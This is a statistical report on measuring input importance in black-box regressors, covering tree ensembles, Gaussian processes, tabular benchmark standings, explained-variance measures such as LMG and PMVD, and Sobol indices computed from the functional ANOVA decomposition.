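# Attributing influence to inputs in tree ensembles, Gaussian processes and other black-box regressors

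## Regression functions, black boxes and what influence can mean

Regression predicts a numerical output, such as a house price or the peak temperature in a climate simulation, from a set of inputs. Attribution estimates how much each input has to do with that output. Linear regression offers an obvious starting point for attribution because each input has one coefficient. Many widely used regressors have no such coefficients. They add up hundreds of decision trees or average over infinitely many candidate functions, and the effect of one input can depend on the values of the others. Statisticians and computer scientists have proposed many scores for attribution in these models, but the scores often disagree, largely because they measure different things.

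### The regression model

The usual model, which Bénard, Da Veiga and Scornet (2021), in *MDA for random forests*, also adopt, is

Y = m(X) + ε.

Here X = (X1, …, Xp) is the list of inputs, Y is the output, and ε is noise that has mean zero and does not depend on X. The regression function m gives the average output m(x) among cases whose inputs equal x. An analyst cannot observe m, but can estimate it by fitting a function f to n rows of data.

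R-squared measures how well f predicts:

R² = 1 − E[(Y − f(X))²] / Var(Y).

R² is 0 for a function that always returns the mean of Y, 1 for a perfect predictor, and negative for anything worse than the mean. Even m usually has an R² below 1. Its R² is Var(m(X)) / Var(Y), so if the noise has the same variance as m(X), no regressor can exceed 0.5.

Two kinds of part make up a function of several inputs. A main effect depends on one input alone. An interaction involves several inputs at once, and no sum of functions of fewer inputs can reproduce it. Horiguchi, Pratola and Santner (2020), in *Assessing variable activity for Bayesian regression trees*, use a small function that contains one of each, with every input spread evenly between 0 and 1:

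f(x) = (x1 − 0.5)(x2 − 0.5) + 0.5(x3 − 0.5).

Raising x3 from 0 to 1 adds 0.5 to the output whatever the other inputs are, so x3 has only a main effect. Raising x1 from 0 to 1 adds 0.5 if x2 is 1, subtracts 0.5 if x2 is 0, and changes nothing if x2 is 0.5. These changes cancel over all values of x2, so x1 has no main effect. By symmetry, neither does x2, so these two inputs influence the output only through their interaction.

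### How trees and Gaussian processes predict

A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no comparisons. In an example from Horiguchi and colleagues with two inputs between 0 and 1, the first comparison is x2 < 0.7. The point (0.9, 0.6) satisfies it and goes left, where the next comparison is x1 < 0.2. The point fails this comparison and goes right to a leaf, which stores the predicted number. Another branch has a third comparison, also on x1. Together, the three comparisons divide the unit square into four rectangles, and the prediction is constant within each.

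The standard algorithm for growing a regression tree tries every available input and many cut-points, keeps the split that reduces squared error the most, and repeats the search inside each part. Each leaf then stores the average output of its training rows. The algorithm needs no extra step to model interactions, because the tree can cut x1 at different places on the two sides of a split on x2.

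A random forest grows several hundred trees and averages their predictions. Each tree is grown on a random resample of the rows, with a random subset of the inputs considered at each split. The average is steadier than a single tree, which changes a lot when the data change a little. Gradient boosting builds its trees in sequence and fits each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones. If the sum so far predicts 20 for a case whose output is 30, the next tree is fitted to the remaining 10. The algorithm multiplies each correction by a learning rate before adding it to the sum, so at a rate of 0.1 a correction of 10 adds only 1. XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost are popular gradient boosting programs.

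BART, short for Bayesian additive regression trees, also sums small trees, but treats the trees as uncertain. It starts from a prior, a probability distribution over possible sets of trees, and uses Bayes' rule to update it with the data. No simple formula gives the updated distribution, called the posterior, so a sampler draws from it. As Horiguchi and colleagues describe it, the sampler takes one tree at a time, subtracts the predictions of all the other trees from the outputs, and redraws that tree to fit the remainder. After going through all the trees, it redraws the noise variance and begins again. This produces many complete ensembles, say a thousand. The average of their predictions is BART's prediction, and the spread of their predictions at a point measures the uncertainty about m there. Any measure of influence computed from BART therefore also has a thousand values, one per ensemble.

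A Gaussian process starts from an assumption about how outputs at different points go together. The analyst chooses a mean, often zero, and a kernel k(x, x′), which gives the assumed covariance between the function's values at x and x′. A common choice is

k(x, x′) = s² exp(−Σⱼ (xⱼ − x′ⱼ)² / 2ℓⱼ²),

where s² is the variance of the function at any one point before any data arrive, and ℓⱼ is the length scale of input j: how far that input must move before the output is expected to change much. Given outputs y at n observed points, the posterior at a new point x is a normal distribution with

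mean k(x, X)[K + σ²I]⁻¹y and variance k(x, x) − k(x, X)[K + σ²I]⁻¹k(X, x).

K is the n-by-n matrix of kernel values between the observed points, k(x, X) lists the kernel values between x and those points, σ² is the noise variance and I is the identity matrix. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) applies the same algebra to inputs that are either 0 or 1. Its kernel multiplies the covariance between two points by exp(−1/ℓⱼ) for each input j on which they differ.

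For example, suppose a model with one input has s² = 1, ℓ = 1 and no noise, and its only observation is an output of 2 at x = 0. At x = 1 the kernel value is 0.61, so the posterior mean is 1.21 and the variance drops from 1 to 0.63. At x = 3 the kernel value is only 0.01, so the posterior is almost the same as the prior, with mean 0.02 and variance very close to 1. If the length scale were 3, the observation would affect the posterior at x = 3 as much as it does at x = 1 here. With n rows of data, the matrix operations take on the order of n³ steps, so doubling the rows multiplies the work by eight.

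These regressors are black boxes because it is hard to see how each input affects a prediction, even when the whole model is open to inspection. Anyone can list every split of a forest and evaluate the forest at any input, but a single prediction takes tens of thousands of operations, by the estimate of Bénard and colleagues, and no parameter shows what a given input does. A Gaussian process looks like an exception because it has one length scale per input, but whether length scales measure influence is a separate question.

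### Four questions about influence

Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, classify importance measures by what is true of an input that scores zero. They do not look for one correct definition of importance, because the meaning of a zero score differs too much between measures.

An input can matter to the fitted function f without mattering in the population, and vice versa. An input is irrelevant to f if changing it never changes f(x), a definition that needs no data distribution. It is irrelevant in the population if Y is statistically independent of it or, under a different definition, if Y is independent of it given all the other inputs. Unlike claims about f, claims about the population must allow for sampling error. A forest grown on a few hundred rows will usually split occasionally on a column of pure noise, so its predictions depend on an input unrelated to Y. Conversely,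 a lender's model may have no input for ethnicity and still give predictions that vary with ethnicity, for instance through postcodes. Such a model fails demographic parity, a fairness criterion that requires predictions to be independent of the protected attribute.

An input can also matter in general but not in a particular case. In the three-input function above, x1 has no effect on the prediction when x2 = 0.5 and a large effect when x2 = 1. A global measure describes influence over the whole distribution of cases, while a local measure describes influence on a single prediction. Raskutti and colleagues define an input as locally irrelevant if changing it slightly leaves the prediction unchanged, or if the prediction's partial derivative with respect to it is zero. That definition is close to useless for trees, because a tree is flat inside each rectangle. At almost every point all of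 its derivatives are zero, even for inputs on which it splits many times. A useful local attribution for a tree ensemble has to compare the case with others some distance away, and someone has to choose those cases.

An input's value for prediction also differs from its causal effect. A barometer reading predicts rain, but moving the needle by hand doesn't make it rain. Raskutti and colleagues call an input causally irrelevant if the distribution of Y stays the same whatever value an outside intervention gives the input. A cause can also be useless for prediction. If smoking harmed the lungs only through tar deposits, and a data set recorded the tar exactly, smoking would add nothing to the prediction of lung function even though it was still a cause. All the regressors above estimate m, a predictive quantity, so a causal interpretation needs assumptions from outside the fit.

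The last distinction is between two aims an analyst may have. Bénard and colleagues separate finding a small set of inputs that predicts as accurately as possible from detecting and ranking every influential input so that experts can look further. These aims lead to different answers when some inputs are near-duplicates. Suppose X1 and X2 are readings from two thermometers on the same wall, with correlation 0.99, and X3 is unrelated to both. All three are normal with variance 1, and Y = X1 + X2 + X3 + ε, where the noise ε also has variance 1. The best R² that any regressor can reach then depends on the available inputs as follows.

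| Inputs available | Best possible R² |
|---|---|
| X1, X2 and X3 | 0.833 |
| X1 and X3 | 0.829 |
| X1 and X2 | 0.666 |
| X1 alone | 0.662 |
| X3 alone | 0.167 |

Removing one thermometer lowers R² by only 0.003, while removing X3 lowers it by 0.167, so someone who can keep only two inputs should keep X3 and one thermometer. By this measure, X3 is the most important input and each thermometer is nearly worthless. Someone who wants to know which inputs are associated with Y gets the opposite order, because either thermometer alone reaches an R² of 0.662 and X3 alone reaches only 0.167. If the thermometers were exact copies, removing either one would not change R², but removing both would lower it by about 0.67. Bénard and colleagues would drop one thermometer to get a small, accurate set of inputs, but keep both when ranking inputs, because two correlated inputs may be distinct physical quantities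 that mean different things to an expert.

### Which regressors lead on tabular data in 2026

An attribution for f is informative about m only so far as f is close to m, so it matters which regressors are accurate. It is no longer true in general that tree ensembles are the most accurate regressors for tabular data (rows of cases and columns of inputs), though the claim is familiar. *Tree Ensemble Explainability through the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition and TreeHFD Algorithm* (Bénard, 2025) repeats it and cites a 2022 benchmark by Grinsztajn and colleagues, in which tree ensembles beat deep neural networks.

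The pretrained tabular model, which its makers call a tabular foundation model, overturned this. Developers train a neural network once, typically on synthetic tables. For a new table, the network takes the labelled rows as context and predicts the remaining rows in one pass, without being fitted to that table. *Seldon TFM family* (Angebault, Atienza and colleagues, 2026) describes this as approximate Bayesian prediction. The synthetic tables act as the prior, and the network works well on a real table to the extent that the table resembles them.

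*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) is a continuously maintained benchmark on which such models now fill the top places. In its standings of 16 November 2026, Seldon came fourth of 109 entries. The three above it included LimiX-2 and Kumo-Tabular, a model that NVIDIA (2026) announced on 29 September. Seldon's confidence interval overlaps those of all three, so the order at the top is unsettled. Tree ensembles rank clearly lower. The best one stood 25th of 99 in an October snapshot given in *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026).

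Cheng and colleagues also give the full rankings on the 44 regression datasets of BeyondArena, a larger and harder collection. Methods are rated by Elo scores, which summarise pairwise comparisons. A 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning a comparison, and XGBoost with default settings is fixed at 1,000. The table shows the best entry for each of six regressors.

| Regressor | Kind | Elo | Average gap in error to the best method on each dataset |
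|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | pretrained | 1,498 | 3.5% |
| RealMLP | neural network tuned to each table | 1,274 | 6.2% |
| CatBoost | boosted trees | 1,182 | 9.1% |
| LightGBM | boosted trees | 1,170 | 7.9% |
| Random forest | averaged trees | 924 | 14.4% |
| Linear model | one coefficient per input | 793 | 24.5% |

Kumo-Tabular leads CatBoost by odds of about six to one. Cheng and colleagues work for a company that has its own model in the comparison, but that model ranks eighth on these datasets, so self-promotion is a poor explanation for the result.

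Pretrained models do not lead on every dataset. Purucker, Tschalzev and colleagues (2026) built BeyondArena and, in *Beyond IID*, tested an earlier generation of pretrained models on all 142 of its datasets, including those for classification. The models were significantly ahead on half of the datasets, level on another fifth and clearly behind on 42. Training sets of more than 100,000 rows and grouped data accounted for the losses. In grouped data, the test cases come from hospitals, countries or customers that are absent from the training rows. Several of the researchers also build pretrained models, which makes the unfavourable results more credible. In September, Jäger, Erickson and colleagues (2026) reported in *TabPFN-3.5* that their own new model ranked first on BeyondArena. Tuned neural networks still did best on BeyondArena's large, grouped and temporal datasets, so trees are not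 necessarily the best choice where pretrained models lose.

Trees keep an advantage in speed and compute. Ioannidis (2026), in *TabBioMed*, compared 23 models on 94 biomedical datasets and found that pretrained models were the strongest family, but tree ensembles and tuned neural networks were often ahead when prediction time or training compute was limited. Huang (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models in Financial Predictions*, found the same trade-off on a single task, forecasting changes in company earnings, where a pretrained model was the most accurate but several tree-based models were faster.

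The BeyondArena standings include neither BART nor Gaussian processes, so they don't show how accurate either is. In the attribution literature, both are used mainly as stand-ins for computer simulations that take too much computation to run often. Pretrained models are black-box regressors in the full sense. With the context rows held fixed, an analyst can evaluate one at any input, but its millions of parameters don't reveal what each input does. Attribution methods that need only evaluations of f therefore work on pretrained models unchanged, while methods that use the splits of a tree do not.

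## Dividing explained variance in linear regression

A linear regression with p inputs has the form

Y = β0 + β1X1 + … + βpXp + ε.

Raising Xj by one unit while holding the other inputs fixed changes the prediction by βj. This coefficient is a poor measure of importance by itself because it depends on units. If an analyst records height in metres instead of centimetres, the coefficient of height grows a hundredfold but the predictions stay the same. An input's share of the explained variance doesn't depend on units, and it is easy to calculate when the inputs are uncorrelated.

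### Uncorrelated inputs

The variance of a sum of uncorrelated terms is the sum of their variances. The term βjXj has variance βj²vj, where vj is the variance of Xj, so

Var(Y) = β1²v1 + … + βp²vp + σ²,

where σ² is the noise variance. Input j explains βj²vj, and dividing by Var(Y) turns this into a share of R².

Suppose Y = 2X1 + X2 + ε, with v1 = 1, v2 = 9 and σ² = 7. Then Var(Y) = 4 + 9 + 7 = 20. X1 explains 0.20 of the variance, X2 explains 0.45, and R² is 0.65. X2 has the smaller coefficient but the larger share, because it varies more. The shares don't depend on units, because switching from centimetres to metres multiplies βj² by 10,000 and divides vj by the same number.

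Several other calculations give the same shares. The squared correlation between X2 and Y is 0.45, dropping X2 from the regression lowers R² by 0.45, and adding it raises R² by 0.45 whether or not X1 is already included. This is why Grömping (2007), in *Estimators of Relative Importance in Linear Regression Based on Variance Decomposition*, calls the answer for uncorrelated inputs simple and unique.

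### Six measures for correlated inputs

Correlation adds a mixed term to Var(Y) for every pair of inputs:

2βjβk√(vjvk)ρjk,

where ρjk is the correlation between Xj and Xk. In the earlier example with two near-duplicate thermometers and an unrelated input X3, Var(Y) is 5.98, and the mixed term contributes 1.98 of it. So a third of the variance exists only because the thermometers move together, and nothing in the regression equation assigns it to one or the other.

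*Variable importance in regression models* (Grömping, 2015) reviews more than a dozen measures for assigning explained variance to inputs. Six of these measures matter most here. R²(S) is the R² of a regression on the set of inputs S.

- The squared correlation of Xj with Y is the R² that Xj reaches alone.
- The loss of R² on removal is R²(all inputs) − R²(all inputs except Xj). It ranks inputs in the same order as the t-statistics in standard regression output.
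- Sequential sums of squares come from entering the inputs one at a time in a chosen order. Each input's share is the rise in R² when it enters.
- The Hoffman–Pratt product, or Pratt measure, is the standardised coefficient of Xj times its correlation with Y, which simplifies to βj Cov(Xj, Y) / Var(Y).
- LMG, named after Lindeman, Merenda and Gold, is the plain average of an input's sequential shares over all p! orders of entry.
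- PMVD, short for proportional marginal variance decomposition, is a weighted average of the same sequential shares. Barry Feldman designed the weights so that an input with a zero coefficient gets nothing.

In the thermometer example, where R² is 0.833, the squared correlations add up to 1.49 because they count the variance explained by both thermometers once for each. The losses on removal add up to only 0.17 because they leave that shared variance out. Sequential shares add up to R², but the thermometer that enters first gets 0.662 and the other gets 0.003. Hoffman–Pratt, LMG and PMVD all give each thermometer 0.333 and X3 0.167. They agree because the thermometers have equal coefficients and X3 is uncorrelated with both.

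For LMG, an input's contribution depends on which inputs entered before it but not on their order, so the calculation needs one regression per subset of inputs, or 1,024 for ten inputs, as Acemoglu, Kleiber and Urban (2026) point out in *Variable Importance in Generalized Linear Models*. They also trace how researchers in different fields rediscovered LMG under names such as hierarchical partitioning and dominance analysis. LMG is also identical to the Shapley value from game theory. The number of regressions doubles with each added input, so the calculation soon becomes impractical. In *Variance-based importance measures for high-dimensional linear model via Johnson indices*, Clouvel, Iooss and Chabridon (2025) could not compute LMG or PMVD for the 34 numerical inputs of a house-price data set, so they used a faster approximation to pick ten inputs and computed both measures for those.

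PMVD gives each order r a weight proportional to

L(r) = ∏ᵢ 1 / [R²(all inputs) − R²(first i inputs in r)], for i = 1, …, p − 1.

The bracket is the variance that remains to be explained after i inputs have entered. An order gets a large weight if its early inputs leave little for the later ones to explain, so weak inputs mostly enter last and receive little credit.

### An input with a zero coefficient

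The measures give different results even in a small example. Let Y = X1 with no noise, and let X2 have a coefficient of zero and a correlation of 0.8 with X1. Both inputs have variance 1. Regressing Y on X1 alone gives an R² of 1, on X2 alone 0.8² = 0.64, and on both together 1.

If X1 enters first, it gets 1 and X2 gets 0. If X2 enters first, it gets 0.64 and X1 gets the remaining 0.36. LMG averages each input's share over the two orders, so X1 gets (1 + 0.36)/2 = 0.68 and X2 gets (0 + 0.64)/2 = 0.32.

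For PMVD, the weight of the order with X1 first involves a division by zero, because X1 leaves nothing for X2 to explain. We can avoid this by giving X2 a small coefficient and taking the limit as it goes to zero. With a coefficient of 0.1, the order with X1 first has a weight of 0.99 and X2 gets a share of 0.01, compared with 0.35 under LMG. In the limit, the weight is 1 and the share of X2 is 0.

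| Measure | X1 | X2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared correlation | 1 | 0.64 | 1.64 |
| Loss of R² on removal | 0.36 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Sequential, X1 first | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Sequential, X2 first | 0.36 | 0.64 | 1 |
| Hoffman–Pratt | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| LMG | 0.68 | 0.32 | 1 |
| PMVD | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Grömping lists four requirements from the literature for judging such measures. Proper decomposition means the shares add up to the explained variance. Non-negativity means no share is below zero. Exclusion means an input with a zero coefficient gets a zero share, and inclusion means an input with a nonzero coefficient gets a nonzero share.

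The table shows which methods fail two of these requirements. Squared correlation and loss on removal fail proper decomposition. Squared correlation, LMG and the sequential shares with X2 entered first all fail exclusion. Testing the other two requirements takes a negative coefficient, so the next table uses one. It keeps the correlation at 0.8 and shows only X2's share.

| Function | Squared correlation | Loss on removal | Hoffman–Pratt | LMG | PMVD |
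|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y = X1 | 0.64 | 0 | 0 | 0.32 | 0 |
| Y = X1 − 0.5X2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | −0.33 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Y = X1 − 0.8X2 | 0 | 0.64 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.39 |

Hoffman–Pratt fails non-negativity in the middle row, where X2 gets −0.33 and X1 gets 1.33. It also fails inclusion in the bottom row, where X2 gets zero because it is uncorrelated with Y, even though adding it to a regression on X1 raises R² from 0.36 to 1. PMVD is the only one of the six that meets all four requirements.

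LMG gives X2 a share of 0.32 in both the top and bottom rows. In the top row, X2 predicts Y well alone but adds nothing to X1, while in the bottom row it is useless alone but indispensable alongside X1. With two inputs, an input's LMG share is the average of its squared correlation with Y and its loss on removal, so you can't tell from the share how large each one is. It would help to report both numbers alongside LMG shares.

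The choice of measure also matters on real data. Grömping regressed a fertility index for 182 Swiss provinces in 1888 on five inputs, with an R² of 0.50. One input, education, is the percentage of army recruits with more than minimal schooling. Another, examination, is the percentage of recruits with the top mark in an army exam. The table gives each input's percentage of the total over all five inputs.

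| Measure | Education | Examination |
|---|---|---|
| Squared correlation | 42.3 | 41.4 |
| Loss of R² on removal | 61.9 | 9.6 |
| Sequential, examination before education | 12.4 | 72.5 |
| Sequential, education before examination | 73.8 | 2.6 |
| Hoffman–Pratt | 59.2 | 25.3 |
| LMG | 45.9 | 38.7 |
| PMVD | 64.0 | 23.5 |

Reversing the order in which the inputs enter the regression changes examination's share from 72.5% to 2.6%, which is enough reason to reject sequential shares unless the inputs have a natural order. The other measures all rank education first, but examination is nearly as important under some and far behind under others.

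### Whether the correlated input deserves credit

If the aim is prediction, the argument against crediting X2 is that it adds nothing once X1 is known. Feldman called an input with a zero coefficient spurious and held that any acceptable measure must satisfy exclusion, meaning that it gives such an input no share.

The case is even stronger when the analyst knows the function, as engineers do when they study a computer simulation, partly to find inputs they can hold constant without affecting the output. Herin, Il Idrissi and colleagues (2022), in *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis*, object that an LMG-style division can give a positive share to a variable that does not appear in the simulation's equations, only because it is correlated with one that does. Specialists call this "Shapley's joke". The dispute continues. Cho and Joseph (2026), in *Measuring Variable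 Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects*, call the problem a "serious issue" and propose selecting the active variables first and dividing the variance only among those.

Grömping defends LMG on causal grounds. A zero coefficient means that X2 adds nothing once X1 is known, which can happen under very different causal structures. If X2 causes X1 and X1 causes Y, as in the earlier example of smoking and tar, then 0.64 of the variance of Y originates in X2, and a share of zero would mislead anyone deciding where to intervene. If instead X1 causes both Y and X2, as air pressure drives both the weather and a barometer needle, then changing X2 does nothing to Y and its share should be zero. Both structures produce the same data, so regression cannot distinguish them.

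The LMG share of 0.32 is the average of 0.64, the answer if X2 causes X1, and 0, the answer if X1 causes X2, so it isn't correct under either structure. Grömping calls this averaging a natural result of not knowing the structure. That is partly fair, but the equal weights are a convention, not an estimate of how likely each structure is. If a third variable drives both inputs, for instance, changing X2 has no effect, just as when X1 causes X2. Grömping also warns that an intervention may change the correlations among the inputs, in which case no division of the old variance predicts the result.

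Clouvel and colleagues add a fifth requirement, called grouping, that highly correlated inputs should get nearly equal shares. This contradicts exclusion. If the correlation in the example rises from 0.8 to 0.99, the LMG shares become 0.51 and 0.49, while the PMVD shares stay at 1 and 0. Grouping is attractive because at a correlation of 0.99, Y = X1 is hard to tell from Y = X2 in a noisy sample. PMVD then assigns nearly all the explained variance to whichever input happens to get the larger estimated coefficient.

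Grömping simulated 500 data sets for each of many settings with four inputs. When the inputs were positively correlated, PMVD shares varied distinctly more across data sets than LMG shares. PMVD shares varied less for inputs whose true coefficient was zero, but overall PMVD's advantages were much smaller than its disadvantages.

*The Importance of Variable Importance* (Coleman, 2022) sums up the usual advice as LMG for explanation and PMVD for prediction. That is a reasonable default, although "explanation" is too strong a word for LMG, which averages over possible causal structures without testing any of them. The same divide appears outside linear regression. Grömping found that importance scores from standard random forests resemble LMG, while scores from forests that choose splits by significance tests resemble PMVD.

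### No agreed theoretical basis

After reviewing all these measures, Grömping concluded that "there is still no convincing theoretical basis for them" and predicted that nobody would ever find an agreed, unique division for correlated inputs. The requirements can't settle which division is right, because the most disputed one, exclusion, is a view about what importance means. Game theory supplies axioms that single out LMG and others that single out PMVD, but they concern sharing a payoff among players, and by Grömping's account nobody had worked out what they imply statistically. She recommends LMG for a crude assessment when there is no good theory of the subject, with PMVD as an alternative for those who care most about what an input adds to the others.

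Thomas, Kwan and Zumbo (2018), in *In defense of Pratt's variable importance axioms*, reply that the Hoffman–Pratt product does have a theoretical basis, because Pratt derived it from axioms that no other measure satisfies. One axiom requires a group of inputs to keep its joint importance when an analyst replaces them with linear combinations of themselves, such as their sum and difference. Grömping finds this unconvincing when the group is correlated with inputs outside it, since the replacement also changes those correlations. The more basic problem is that the product can be negative, as in the shares of 1.33 and −0.33 above. Grömping reports that present-day advocates treat negative products as abnormal cases to investigate before drawing conclusions. That is sensible, but it means that the product cannot always be read as a share of explained variance.

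Agreement between methods is also weak evidence that they are right. Researchers have been reassured that LMG gives nearly the same results as relative weights, a faster method that first replaces the inputs with uncorrelated substitutes. *Using Explained Variance Allocation to analyse Importance of Predictors* (Wallard, 2015) shows that the two methods are algebraically identical when there are two inputs, so their agreement doesn't show whether either is right. LMG remains the most popular choice, and Acemoglu and colleagues still start by observing that no unique method exists.

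### What the easy case relies on

All this disagreement comes from correlation alone, since the function in the 0.8 example is still linear and known exactly. The simple formula βj²vj depends on four supports:

- One parameter per input. The coefficient βj and the variance vj are enough to compute the share of Xj, with no need to look at the rest of the function.
- Additivity. Each term of the function contains a single input, so no variance comes from interactions.
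- Uncorrelated inputs. The mixed terms are zero, and an input adds the same amount to R² whatever entered before it.
- A single fixed fitted function. Least squares gives one set of coefficients for a given data set, so each input has one share, with no variation between random seeds or posterior draws.

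## Functional ANOVA and Sobol indices when inputs are independent

An analyst can compute variance shares for a function that has no coefficients, such as a random forest, because the calculation needs only averages of the function over some inputs while the others stay fixed. However, the inputs must be independent, not just uncorrelated. If X1 is symmetric around zero, for example, X1 and X1² are uncorrelated, but X1 determines X1². Dependent inputs need a different decomposition.

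The shares in this section divide Var(f(X)), the output variance of a deterministic function f. Noise arises only when the shares must be estimated.

### From a table of averages to a function

The method extends the analysis of variance, or ANOVA, which Fisher and Mackenzie introduced in 1923 for designed experiments. Suppose a field trial gives these crop yields:

| | No fertiliser | Fertiliser | Average |
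|---|---|---|---|
| Low water | 10 | 14 | 12 |
| High water | 12 | 24 | 18 |
| Average | 11 | 19 | 15 |

The grand mean is 15. Plots with high water average 3 more than that and plots with low water 3 less, so the main effect of water is ±3. The main effect of fertiliser is ±4. For a plot with both, the mean and main effects add up to 15 + 3 + 4 = 22, but the yield is 24, so the interaction is +2. It is +2 or −2 for every plot. The mean squares of the three effects are 9, 16 and 4, which sum to 29, the variance of the four yields. Water therefore accounts for 31% of the variance, fertiliser for 55% and their interaction for 14%.

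Mase, Owen and Seiler (2022), in *Variable importance without impossible data*, get from here to an arbitrary function by replacing averages over cells with expectations over the distribution of the inputs:

1. The constant is f0 = E[f(X)].
2. The main effect of input j is fj(xj) = E[f(X) | Xj = xj] − f0.
3. The interaction of inputs j and k is fjk(xj, xk) = E[f(X) | Xj = xj, Xk = xk] − fj(xj) − fk(xk) − f0.
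4. For a larger set of inputs u, fix the inputs in u, average f over the rest, and subtract the components of all smaller sets contained in u.

The component for a set of inputs therefore contains only the part that its smaller subsets don't account for. When u contains every input, there is nothing left to average over, and the component is what remains of f after subtracting all the others, so the components add up to f exactly. This is the functional ANOVA, or Hoeffding decomposition. Classical ANOVA is the special case in which each input has a few equally likely levels and the table covers every combination. According to *Variance components and generalized Sobol' indices* (Owen, 2012), Hoeffding published the general version in 1948, and Sobol reached it in 1969 by expanding the function in simple orthogonal functions and grouping the terms that involve the same inputs.

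A function can be written as a sum in many ways. For instance, (x1 − 0.5)(x2 − 0.5) equals x1x2 − 0.5x1 − 0.5x2 + 0.25, and in that form x1 seems to have an effect of its own. The functional ANOVA rules out this form by requiring each component to average to zero over any one of its inputs, whatever the values of its other inputs. If x1 is uniform between 0 and 1, the term −0.5x1 averages −0.25, so it doesn't meet the requirement.

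Only one decomposition meets this requirement, as Panin (2019), in *Risk of estimators for Sobol' sensitivity indices based on metamodels*, also notes. To see why, take any decomposition that meets it and average over all inputs outside a set u. Because the inputs are independent, every component that contains an outside input vanishes. What remains is

E[f(X) | Xu] = the sum of the components of u and all its subsets.

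Solving this for the smallest sets first gives back the four steps above, so there is no freedom left.

The same requirement makes the components uncorrelated. Two different components always differ in at least one input, which appears in one of them and not in the other. Averaging their product over that input first gives zero. When we square f − f0 and take the expectation, all the cross terms therefore drop out, and

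Var(f(X)) = sum of Vu over all non-empty sets u, where Vu = Var(fu(Xu)).

In a linear function with independent inputs, the main effect of Xj is βj(xj − E[Xj]) and there are no interactions, so Vj = βj²vj, as before. In the earlier example Y = 2X1 + X2 + ε, the function has variance 13, of which X1 contributes 4 (31%) and X2 9 (69%). Multiplying these shares by the R² of 0.65 gives 0.20 and 0.45, their shares of Var(Y).

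### First-order, higher-order and total indices

Sobol indices are these variances divided by Var(f(X)). The first-order index of input j is

Sj = Var(E[f(X) | Xj]) / Var(f(X)).

The second-order index Sjk is Vjk / Var(f(X)), and indices for three or more inputs follow the same pattern. The total index Tj adds up the indices of every set that contains input j. It also equals

Tj = E[Var(f(X) | all inputs except Xj)] / Var(f(X)),

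because the other inputs together explain exactly the components without Xj.

| Index | Question |
|---|---|
| First-order, Sj | By what share would the output variance fall, on average, if we learned Xj? |
| Second-order, Sjk | What share comes from Xj and Xk jointly, beyond their main effects? |
| Total, Tj | What share would remain, on average, if we knew every input except Xj? |

Mazo (2024), in *A new paradigm for global sensitivity analysis*, recommends first-order indices for choosing a single uncertain input to measure more precisely, and total indices for choosing which inputs to fix at arbitrary values to simplify a model. A total index is zero exactly when the output does not depend on the input, apart from cases of probability zero. First-order indices lack this property, so Mazo proposes starting the theory from total indices and deriving the others from them.

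### An active input with a first-order index of zero

The three-input function from the beginning of the report shows the difference:

f(x) = (x1 − 0.5)(x2 − 0.5) + 0.5(x3 − 0.5).

The inputs are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, so each has mean 0.5 and variance 1/12, and f0 is zero. The effect of x1 averages to zero over x2, and the effect of x2 averages to zero over x1, so f1 and f2 are zero everywhere. The main effect of x3 is 0.5(x3 − 0.5), with variance 1/4 × 1/12 = 1/48. The only other component is the interaction (x1 − 0.5)(x2 − 0.5). Its factors are independent with mean zero, so its variance is the product of theirs, 1/144. The total variance is 1/48 + 1/144 = 1/36.

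| Input | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0% | 25% |
| x2 | 0% | 25% |
| x3 | 75% | 75% |
| Sum | 75% | 125% |

An analyst who discards inputs with a first-order index of zero would discard x1 and x2, and lose a quarter of the output variance. The zeros are still correct, because a first-order index measures how much learning one input alone reduces the output variance on average, and learning only x1 or only x2 doesn't reduce it. Gao and Zhao (2024), in *Counterfactual Explainability and Analysis of Variance*, give a more extreme case. Two independent inputs are each −1 or 1 with equal probability, and the output is their product. Each input alone is statistically independent of the output, so both first-order indices are zero, yet both total indices are 100%.

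Total indices can add up to more than one because each interaction counts in full towards the total index of every input involved. They are therefore not shares, as in the linear case, and a pie chart of them would be misleading. Hoyt and Owen (2020), in *Efficient estimation of the ANOVA mean dimension*, use their sum to measure the average number of inputs in a component, weighted by variance. Here that is 1 × 0.75 + 2 × 0.25 = 1.25. It is 1 for an additive function and can be as high as the number of inputs. For a neural network that recognises handwritten digits from 784 pixels, they found values between 1.35 and 2.0 for its final scores, which rules out any sizeable interaction among a hundred pixels. That result assumes independent pixels, but the pixels of real handwriting are far from independent.

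The difference Tj − Sj is the share of variance from input j's interactions. *Kernel-based ANOVA decomposition and Shapley effects* (2021) therefore recommends reading the two indices together. In the example, the difference is zero for x3 and 25 percentage points for x1.

All of these indices depend on the distribution of the inputs as well as on the function. Mase and colleagues illustrate this with measles. Suppose that people who are not exposed never catch it, that exposed people catch it with probability 0.90 if they are not immunised, and that the probability is 0.03 if they are. With exposure and immunisation independent, the formulas give:

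| Population | Exposure, first-order | Immunisation, first-order | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% exposed, 5% immunised | 95.1% | 0.2% | 4.7% |
| 95% exposed, 95% immunised | 0.7% | 94.3% | 5.0% |

The biology is the same in both rows, but who falls ill depends mainly on exposure where hardly anyone meets the virus and on immunisation where nearly everyone does. An index computed with uniform inputs, a common default for simulators, may therefore be a poor guide to which inputs matter in a population where they are distributed differently.

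### Estimating the indices by sampling

A function of p inputs has 2^p − 1 components apart from the constant. That is 7 for three inputs, 1,023 for ten and over a million for twenty. Computing each component also requires averaging over all the inputs outside it, and with ten inputs, a grid of ten values per input has ten billion points.

Fortunately, first-order and total indices don't require the components. The usual method, known as pick-freeze, compares the outputs at two points that share some of their coordinates. Draw two independent points x and z from the input distribution. For the total index of the first input, replace only x1:

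T1 × Var(f(X)) = ½ E[(f(x1, x2, …, xp) − f(z1, x2, …, xp))²].

Given the shared inputs, the two outputs are independent draws from the same distribution, and half the mean squared difference between two such draws is their variance. For the first-order index, keep x1 and replace everything else:

S1 × Var(f(X)) = Cov(f(x1, x2, …, xp), f(x1, z2, …, zp)).

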